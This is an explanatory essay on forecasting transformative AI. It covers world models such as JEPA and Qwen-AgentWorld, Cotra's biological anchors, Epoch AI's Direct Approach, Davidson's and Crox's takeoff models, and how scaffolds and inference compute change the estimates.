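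Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof that one version of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position, up to a rotation. The proof requires those variables to follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data to cover the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated two-joint arm, the network recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) when it learned from evenly spread examples. When the examples came from an agent pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This complicates the argument that AI should learn by acting, because an agent that pursues its goal well encounters only a small part of the possible situations.

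These improvements have come quickly, but mostly in small simulated worlds. A JEPA's plans are also harder for people to check than a language model's written plans. In H-JEPA a subgoal is a list of numbers, and the researchers had to train separate networks to turn it into a picture.

### Worlds made of pixels and worlds made of text

Google's Genie 4, from October 2026, is a world model of the kind LeCun wanted to avoid. It generates an environment with sound and dialogue that a user can walk through and change by giving instructions. Google calls such environments a "key stepping stone" to AGI because agents could train in them. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* reports that the environments stay coherent for only a few minutes and that objects in them drift or vanish. An agent trained in them might therefore learn the wrong rules about how objects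 behave.

PAN 2, which Xing's institute released in November, combines the two approaches. It predicts a change in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then reconstructs the video so people can compare the prediction with what happens.

A world model can also work entirely in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that takes a command and the earlier exchanges and predicts the computer's output, whereas an ordinary agent takes the computer's state and produces a command. The model can simulate a terminal, a search engine, a phone and four other kinds of software environment, with screens represented as structured text instead of pixels. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions, using further pretraining, examples of reasoning and then RL.

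Qwen-AgentWorld is both a language model and a world model, and its ability to simulate responses is not unusual among language models. On its developers' own test of how closely a simulated response matches the real one, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.3. The version of Qwen without world-model training scored 54.7.

The team used it to improve agents in two ways. First, it served as a simulator in which another model practised by RL. Second, the team trained an agent to predict what its own commands would do, gave it no practice at using tools, and then tested it on tasks that required them. The table shows some results for agents based on Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model.

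| Use of world modelling | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator for practice | Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Simulator for practice | WideSearch (collecting facts online) | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Agent learns to predict | Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Agent learns to predict | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Agent learns to predict | SWE-bench Verified | 64.5 | 67.9 |

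For WideSearch, the simulator generated fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030, so the agent could find the answers only by searching. Agents that practised this way scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for those that practised with a real search engine. The simulated engine was instructed to withhold complete answers, so the agent had to open the pages and read them. Some of the advantage may therefore come from harder exercises, which developers could perhaps also build with a real engine. The simulator's quality also mattered, since the Claw-Eval score rose by only 1.3 points when the simulator was an ordinary Qwen model.

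One task shows how learning to predict can help. A mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model expected that changing the delivery route would fix this, and it tried one route after another until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it fixed the list of valid addresses. Across Terminal-Bench, the share of its explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The team compared the agent only with the same agent before the training, so the same amount of other RL training might have helped as much.

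The Qwen Team also cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. This supports LeCun's view that world models matter, but the proof doesn't specify the kind of network, and a language model could learn a world model from text. In a 2022 experiment that Transformer describes, a small GPT model was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. Other researchers trained networks on driving directions in New York and found that they made nearly perfect predictions even though their internal map was incoherent. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a good world model, whether the model is trained on text or video.

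Some developers keep part of the world model outside the network. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the simulator is itself an agent, instructed to read a stored record of the current state, look up the relevant rules and check what the episode has already revealed before it produces the next observation. If a command deleted a file an hour ago, the record still shows the file as deleted. This is a scaffold around a language model, and it deals with the same problem that makes objects vanish in Genie 4.

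### Research without a body

Cogentic's proofs and the translation of Bun did not require a robot, and Cotra came to think automating software engineering might be enough to start the transformation. The first transformative AI may therefore not need this physical skill.

A language model without a body would be limited because experiments and factories still require manual work. Even AI research depends on chips, and a better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chip. People could do the manual work under the system's direction, but the number of people available would limit how much gets done.

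A simple example illustrates the limit. Suppose half of all workers do computer work and half do manual work, and every product needs both in fixed proportions. If AI takes over all the computer work and everyone who did it moves to a manual job, output doubles. At 25% growth a year, within the range that Cotra calls transformative, that doubling would take about three years. Growth would then slow again unless each manual worker could produce more or robots took over some of the manual work.

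Real economies are more flexible than this, and better designs would make manual workers more productive too. A system without a body could also design the robots or train the networks that control them. That system might then be the first transformative AI, even if most of the growth came later from machines with bodies.

### Learning a new skill quickly

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, raises an objection that applies even to work on a computer. He argues that being good at a task is poor evidence of intelligence if the system has had enormous amounts of practice at it, and that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns something new. The original ARC-AGI puzzles therefore give a few examples of a pattern, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new case.

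Driving is an example of how much more experience AI needs than people do to learn a skill. Transformer's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation. The ratio exaggerates the gap, since the writer had already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo's total includes miles driven after its cars could drive well. But even a much smaller ratio would be a problem in fields where experience is scarce.

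A company can often tolerate inefficient learning because every copy of an AI agent benefits from what is learned. If an agent needs 1,000 attempts to learn a programming skill and each takes ten minutes, 100 copies can finish in under two hours. If each attempt is a week-long laboratory experiment, 100 copies need ten weeks and 100 sets of equipment. If only one set exists, learning takes about 19 years.

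Language models can also learn from a few examples in the prompt, and a scaffold can save the lesson as a note. This answers part of Chollet's objection. Learning this way works best when the new skill combines things the model already knows, and less well when the skill needs long practice. Simulation may help provide that practice. The Qwen Team expanded a small pool of real recordings into 4,000 practice environments. But a simulator can't supply facts that nobody has measured about a new material or disease.

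### How long a new kind of network would take

Even if language models lack something essential, the delay might be short. Scott Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten post gave the nine-year estimate described earlier, also argues that AI companies have little reason to put most of their researchers on new designs while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, many more people would start looking for new designs, and the next advance might come sooner than past waiting times suggest.

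An idea also needs time to become a useful system. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and GPT-4 came out almost six years later. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They need far more data, and video of everyday actions is harder to collect than text. However, companies now have much more computing power than in 2017 and would know how to develop a promising design.

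Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Language models might find those ideas themselves, which would bring AGI sooner. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks this is possible but unlikely to happen soon, because he expects language models to have trouble going beyond the methods that produced them. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

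If that happened, the first AGI might be a JEPA or something nobody has thought of yet, while the first transformative AI would have been the group of language-model agents that invented it.

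## Compute-based forecasts that assume one trained model

Nobody can predict when a new kind of network will be invented, so the best-known forecasts of transformative AI leave that possibility out. They assume that a large enough network of an existing kind would suffice, and estimate when a developer could afford to train it.

The calculation needs three numbers. *R* is the training compute that a transformative model would need with today's algorithms, *C* is the compute of the largest training run today, and *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Open Philanthropy gives the example that one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten spent with 2020 software. If growth is steady, developers can afford the model after

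*t* = log(*R*/*C*) / log(*g*) years

Suppose *R* is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, *C* is the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, and *g* is 2.5. The wait is then about 29 years, or until 2049 if we count from 2020. A tenfold error in *R* moves this date by two and a half years. An error in *g* compounds every year, and raising it from 2.5 to 3 brings the date forward by almost five years.

### From a brain to a training run

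Cotra estimated *R* by comparing the model with the human brain. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, an estimate that comes from Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra says the main objection is that the brain may do much more computation, for instance inside the neurons. But the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse for neurons to account for most of the total.

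Cotra then assumed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The factor of ten combines two adjustments. The model would need ten times less computation because it wouldn't have to do everything a brain does, but a hundred times more because human designs are often that much worse than nature's. A camera, for example, captures less detail than an eye and takes more energy to make.

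Cotra then converted this into a number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per run, and Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 runs per second to be enough, partly because a model producing one token per run would then speak, read and write at about human speed. From these ranges, Cotra chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters.

The model also needs data, and the amount depends on how soon feedback arrives. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length. It is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. For predicting text it can be a single token. For a model that writes whole novels and receives a rating only for the finished book, it could be years. The full formula is

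training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the horizon length in seconds, and *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of horizons a network with *P* parameters has to learn from.

In one example, Cotra uses *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8 to estimate the compute needed to train a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. The model has 3 billion parameters, runs on 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and gets useful feedback after an hour of play. The estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $200 million at the price Cotra assumed. With the same constants, the transformative model needs 6.5 × 10^14 horizons. Training it takes 2.3 × 10^34 FLOP if each horizon lasts an hour and 2 × 10^38 FLOP if each lasts a year.

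### Six anchors and a date

Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty and divided it into three ranges. These ranges and three other comparisons with biology make up the six "anchors". The table gives their median requirements and weights, taken from Epoch AI's guide to the report.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
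| Short horizon | Feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

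The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The medium and long medians are about 7 and 20 times lower than the formula gives for the middle of each range, but these gaps are small compared with the spread between anchors.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in 32 years (about a billion seconds). Cotra's median is far higher, partly because a requirement that low would have implied a good chance that a system like AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was already transformative. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny worm.

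To project what developers could afford, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, until both trends reached limits. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy. Combining these projections with the anchors gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

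### One model, many copies

Cotra chose a single model for convenience. In the interview with Filan, she calls it a "proxy" and says she estimated the cost of training one model that would transform the economy "if many copies of it were deployed everywhere". She adds that transformative AI might not take that form. It could come sooner if developers trained several specialised models and combined them with ordinary programming to transform the economy before any single model could, or later if suitable data or training environments were missing.

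Assuming one trained model affects the calculation in two places. The first is the estimate of 0.1 to 10 runs per second, under which each step of human-speed work is roughly one run of one network. A system that called a smaller network hundreds of times per second could do the same amount of arithmetic with far fewer parameters, and would then need less training data.

The second is the horizon length. Cotra argues that for one model to have a transformative impact "on its own", it would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Ordinary training is much less efficient. GPT-3, for example, had processed about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job. So developers would have to train the model to be good at learning. The long-horizon anchor is based mainly on the fact that when natural selection did this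 for animals, the feedback came over generations of months or years.

Cotra also describes a way to avoid training on long-horizon tasks. People make long-term decisions by combining short steps of reasoning, so developers could train a model on the short steps, combine many of them in a long chain or a search tree, and then train the model to imitate the result. A scaffold could combine the steps. Shortening the horizon from a year to an hour would lower the compute requirement by a factor of nearly 9,000.

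### Counting parameters

Two other estimates use language models more directly. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak very roughly estimates that the language models of the time would have to grow to 10 to 100 trillion parameters to replace people in many kinds of remote work. Google's PaLM had about half a trillion. One reason is that scores on a large collection of tests rose only with the logarithm of model size. Another is that a worker has to remember last week's work and get through long interactions, where even a 5% error rate per step soon adds up.

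A model ten times as large needs about ten times as much text, so its training costs a hundred times as much. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, Barak calculates $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion, at 2022 prices. With the same ratio of text to parameters as the hypothetical trillion-parameter model in the first section, training these models would take about 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP. Both figures are lower than any of Cotra's horizon anchors, mainly because Barak starts from models that learn by predicting the next token and adds no compute for slower feedback.

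To estimate the running cost, Barak first assumes that the trained network runs once per token spoken, or about 10,000 times an hour, which would cost $10 an hour for the smaller model. But a worker also has to think, and a reliable system may need to make 10 to 100 attempts and choose the best, so he raises the number of runs to between 100,000 and a million an hour. That would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour for the smaller model and ten times that for the larger. He also writes that the model might be the "core" of a system that replaces a worker but "will not be the whole of it", and the training estimate leaves out the other parts.

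### Inferring a requirement from prediction loss

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" bases its forecast on scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how loss falls as developers add parameters and text. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer, quotes the group's description of the method as extrapolating and interpreting the loss that these laws predict.

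Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the excess loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies of human writing. Imagine a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. If the excess loss is *D*, each token gives an ideal judge about *D* units of evidence, so the judge reaches odds of 10 to 1 after

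*k* = ln(10) / *D* tokens

If *D* is 0.01, *k* is 230 tokens. Human judges are less perceptive, so Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* multiplies *k* by a slowdown factor with a median of 53.1. A person would need about 12,000 tokens, the length of a research paper. If a model can write a paper that long before a capable reader can tell its text from a human's, it can presumably do the work of writing such papers. A forecaster can therefore choose a length of text, calculate the excess loss a model would need, and use the scaling law to find the compute that achieves it.

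The result is very sensitive to the slowdown factor, which comes from an internal poll at Epoch AI. The factor's 15th percentile is 9.84 and its 85th is 290. If every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the excess loss, lowering the factor from 290 to 9.84 multiplies the compute requirement by about 3 billion.

Here the assumption of one network is built into the loss. The scaling law describes a network that runs once per token, without tools, revision or checks on its output. A system with those things might write an excellent paper even if the network inside it had a high excess loss, and the paper might still be easy to recognise as machine-written. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as a soft upper bound. It also lowers the probability of requirements around 10^25 FLOP or less, because the largest training run had already reached that level.

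*A proposed method for forecasting AI*, which introduced the idea, gives a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a hard upper limit of 10^40. In a reply under a later post, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, its author personally estimates around 10^32, deliberately going a few factors of ten below the bound. These numbers overlap with Cotra's estimates for short and medium horizons, which is some support for both, but the ranges are so wide that agreement was likely.

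### Davidson's collection of AIs

*Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson 2023) still compares required and affordable compute, but adds the effect of partial automation. AI that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks attracts investment and helps with research, so AI can do the remaining four fifths sooner. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

The definitions allow for a larger system. AGI can be one system or a collection, and according to a footnote, the framework "most naturally" implies many AIs. An AI counts as able to do a task if organisations could profitably build whatever the task requires within a year, which could include a scaffold. But the compute requirement is still a single number, which the model compares with the largest training run. Davidson's original value was 10^36 effective FLOP for full automation. Many AIs can share the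 work after training, but the calculation doesn't add up the compute used to train several different networks.

*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) gives the original model's date for full automation as around 2040. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 2043.

### How fast effective compute grew

Alexander's 2026 post examines what went wrong with these dates. According to Epoch AI data, physical training compute grew 3.6-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold.

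The 3.6 for the forecasts is probably too high. It is also the measured growth of physical compute, so it may be a slip. Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original settings at about 2.5-fold, and the rates that Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5. The simple formula from the start of this section shows what the difference does to the date, with a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP and a start at 10^23 in 2020:

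| Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold | 21 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |

The first row comes close to Cotra's median of 2052, and the last is close to what many forecasters now expect.

The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of programs that recognise images. By 2019 such a program needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, which is an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold, because a transformative model would have to improve at many things and nobody could optimise for it directly. The measured rate was 3-fold. The gap between these two rates accounts for between half and four fifths of the total error in growth, depending on whether the forecasts' overall growth rate was 2.5-fold or 3.6-fold a year.

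Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on one task than on another, and that it is faster on harder tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had written that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. nostalgebraist pointed this out in an early critique, though mainly to support a different complaint, that the forecast depended on computer chips continuing to get cheaper.

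Spending has also grown faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That is growth of about 4-fold a year, whereas Cotra assumed 1.4-fold a year after 2025. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure the cost of a training run. According to the discussion under Crox's post, training GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, out of about $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024.

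### Crox's two corrections

Crox changed both the growth rates and the compute requirement in Davidson's model, which had forecast full automation in 2040. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth as training became more expensive and averaged several scenarios, arriving at 2030. Alexander writes that the model gives about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but doesn't mention the lower requirement.

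The lower requirement is based on Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes a million times more effective FLOP, which let Crox extrapolate to full automation. The 2.5% is hard to verify, and Crox gives 1–10% as the plausible range. The most aggressive scenario, which assumes 10% and a smaller gap, predicted full automation by the end of 2026, which now looks too early. The conservative scenario predicts it in about 2035.

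Growth at the recent rate also can't go on indefinitely. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious obstacle at about 10^29 physical FLOP, and chip production and data at about 10^30. If transformative AI needs much more compute than those limits allow, better algorithms will have to make up the difference.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. According to Alexander, he didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new way of building AI whose effect couldn't be modelled as a steady gain in efficiency. For example, nobody could buy an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but it was easy by 1920. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so the forecast date should be earlier.

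An older summary of the exchange, *Bio Anchors*, adds that Yudkowsky thought the right comparison for training lay between evolution and a human childhood, with new methods moving it towards childhood. In Cotra's table, these two anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that is a difference of 33 years, so someone who accepted only that the right comparison lies between them would learn little about when transformative AI will arrive.

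Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late but, so far, wrong about why. No new method has replaced deep learning, and scaling has mostly continued to work as Cotra expected. The closest thing to a break from this pattern was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which Alexander considers too small a change to explain the error in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Reasoning models are still the best evidence against assuming that a system runs its network once per step, because much of their improvement came from computation that a training estimate leaves out.

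Alexander also uses METR's measurements to rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people hours and hasn't transformed the world. But METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, while Cotra's is the delay before feedback during training. Cotra expected some skills learned over short horizons to carry over to longer ones. A model that learned mainly from next-token prediction can therefore work for hours without any long-horizon training, and it may only need to be larger to transform the world.

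### Growth rates or the single model?

The growth rates caused most of the error in Cotra's date. With growth at 2.5-fold a year, replacing one model with a system would have to cut the compute requirement by a factor of about ten million, to around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, to move the simple formula's date from 2049 to 2031. The largest saving that follows from Cotra's own argument is removing the need for long horizons. That would lower the long-horizon estimate by a factor of only about 9,000 and bring its date forward by ten years. The median would move much less, because the long-horizon anchor has only 20% of the weight. Alexander reports that using only the anchor for horizons of hours to days hardly changes the forecast.

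*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a separate test of the Direct Approach, had a similar result. It replaced Epoch AI's inputs with those of forecasters from a 2022 tournament. Most of the resulting change in the model's output came from the forecasters' different expectations about spending and algorithmic progress.

Davidson's date is less clear-cut, because the lower requirement moved it at least as much as the growth rates did. Crox lowered the requirement because existing AI could already do some research tasks, not because several models could replace one. But people normally use that AI with tools, which Davidson's definition allows. The figure of 2 × 10^32 may therefore already include some of the benefit of a larger system, and a forecaster who subtracted more for scaffolds could count that benefit twice.

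## How a scaffolded system changes the compute estimate

To correct a compute forecast for scaffolds, a forecaster has to express a scaffold's benefit in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a measure for this called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement, and they calculate it in four steps:

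1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the scaffold or other enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide to get the gain, *C*′/*C*.

They ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, which usually gave only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, had 6.7 billion parameters and could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. The table shows some other estimates.

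| Enhancement | Gain | Extra training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, trained to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
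| Second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to use tools and write out their reasoning. A forecaster who multiplied a 2026 model's compute by the old gains would count those abilities twice. The LATS figure also measures the gain over a prompt containing a few solved examples, a much weaker baseline than a plain agent loop.

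A gain on one test may not carry over to other work. A calculator helps with arithmetic but does little for an essay, whereas more training compute tends to improve almost everything. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how much several enhancements would add when combined, or how the gains change as models grow. The scaffold studies of 2026 don't fill this gap, because they mostly report results in points or dollars. Converting those results to compute would require the scores of similar models trained with different amounts of it.

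### From a gain to a date

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a compute-equivalent gain of *G* brings the forecast date forward by

log(*G*) / log(*g*) years

The growth rates from the previous section give these results:

| Growth per year | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 1.9 years |

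The faster models improve, the less time a given scaffold saves. Epoch AI now estimates that physical training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With a threefold annual gain from algorithms, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a scaffold equivalent to a 10-fold increase in effective compute saves only about ten months.

Before subtracting those months, the forecaster has to check that the growth rate doesn't already include gains from scaffolds. Estimates of how much a new algorithm adds to effective compute depend on how performance is measured. If the measure is pretraining loss, a scaffold can't affect it, so the scaffold's gain is a separate correction. If the measure is the benchmark scores of complete systems, some of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from better scaffolds.

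Suppose complete systems improve as if effective compute grew 20-fold a year, including a factor of 2 from scaffolds. Over three years, scaffolds contribute a factor of 8. A forecaster who uses the 20-fold rate for those years and also divides the compute requirement by 8 to account for scaffolds counts them twice and gets a date about eight months too early.

The choice of measure can make a large difference. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* uses capability scores, and several of its estimates correspond to a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year. One commenter finds these figures plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but thinks they overestimate algorithmic progress, for reasons that don't affect estimates based on pretraining.

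### Paying for several networks

Under the rule 6 × *N* × *D*, training compute grows with the square of *N* if developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters. Three networks of size *N* then cost three times as much as one, while a single network of size 3*N* costs nine times as much. For the imaginary trillion-parameter model, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the comparison is:

- three networks with a trillion parameters each: 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP
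- one network with three trillion parameters: 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP

Whether a team of networks saves compute depends on what it replaces. If three small networks can do the work of the large one, the requirement falls to a third, and the date comes about five and a half months earlier at 10.7-fold annual growth. If one small network would have come equally close and the system needs two more, the requirement triples and the date comes later by the same amount.

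Specialists can also share their pretraining. In the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined, further training typically took less than 1% of the original compute. At that rate, three specialists made from one base model would take less than 1.03 times the compute of the base model alone. But developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning (RL). If RL for each model took as much compute as pretraining, three specialists would need four times the pretraining compute in total, and one general model would need twice the pretraining compute.

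The factor of nine also depends on having more text for the larger network. If the three-trillion-parameter network must be trained on the same 20 trillion tokens as the smaller ones, its training takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the three smaller ones together. A shortage of text therefore removes the team's advantage in this calculation, though it would also make the large network worse.

### How many workers the chips can run

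A trained system also has to do enough work to change the economy. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* explains the main argument for very fast growth in these terms. Nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double the number of AI chips, and with it the number of AI workers. *Counting AGIs* calculates that number as

AI workers = available compute / inference compute per worker

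People often assume that the company runs the system on the chips that trained it. The twenty thousand machines that trained the imaginary model perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The model needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the machines can produce 10 million tokens a second, enough for a million workers at 10 tokens a second each. The right rate per worker is uncertain, since the estimates in *Counting AGIs* range from 1.2 tokens a second, a typical typing speed, to 13.3, a generous allowance for one person's thinking, speaking and writing.

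If each worker needs 50 parallel calls to the model, the same machines can run only 20,000 workers. Processing input also takes compute. In the Bun port, Claude processed almost nine new input tokens for every token it wrote, and at that ratio the number of workers would fall to about 2,100.

But a system that makes 50 calls at once may also work faster than a person. The Bun port took at most 704 instance-days (64 instances for 11 days), while Sumner estimated the work at three engineer-years, or 1,095 calendar days. By that estimate, each instance did the work of at least one and a half engineers while it ran. Dividing by 50 is correct only if the system needs all 50 calls to match one person's pace.

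*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips companies could build from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's best models, agents running day and night could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could supply as many as about 8 billion employees.

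Li and Bye count one continuously running session as one agent. If it took 50 sessions to replace one employee, their range for the best models would fall from 140–700 million to 2.8–14 million. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so the AI workforce would go from larger than the human one to at most a seventh of its size. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. If each step needed 50 calls, that speed advantage would disappear.

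FLOP are also a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run, because the chip has to store each agent's long prompt and move data quickly. Epoch AI's inference index is based on an agent with 262,000 tokens already stored and about 1,000 new ones in each request. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 chip can handle eight times as much of this work as the older H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic speed. In a test with one real model, however, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and hardware, avoids converting from FLOP by measuring how many simultaneous agents a system can support per megawatt of power.

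Even this growing capacity may not be enough. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A scaffold that makes many model calls per task would have to compete with other uses for the same chips.

### A scaffold now or a larger model later

A scaffold that reduces the training compute needed can increase the total compute used over the system's life. A scaffold like LATS gives a gain equivalent to ten times as much training compute, but uses 80 times as much inference compute. A company could instead train a model with ten times as much compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, that model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and need about 3.2 times as much compute per token.

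Suppose the plain trillion-parameter model would use a million tokens on a task. The scaffold takes 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per task, while the larger model takes 6.3 × 10^18 but first needs about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP of extra training. After roughly 7 million tasks, the larger model has used less total compute. This fits Brown's view that runs using a lot of compute preview what later models will do with less.

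Falling prices may soon make the expensive system affordable anyway. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

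At 13-fold a year, a system that costs 50 times too much becomes affordable in about a year and a half:

log(50) / log(13) ≈ 1.5 years

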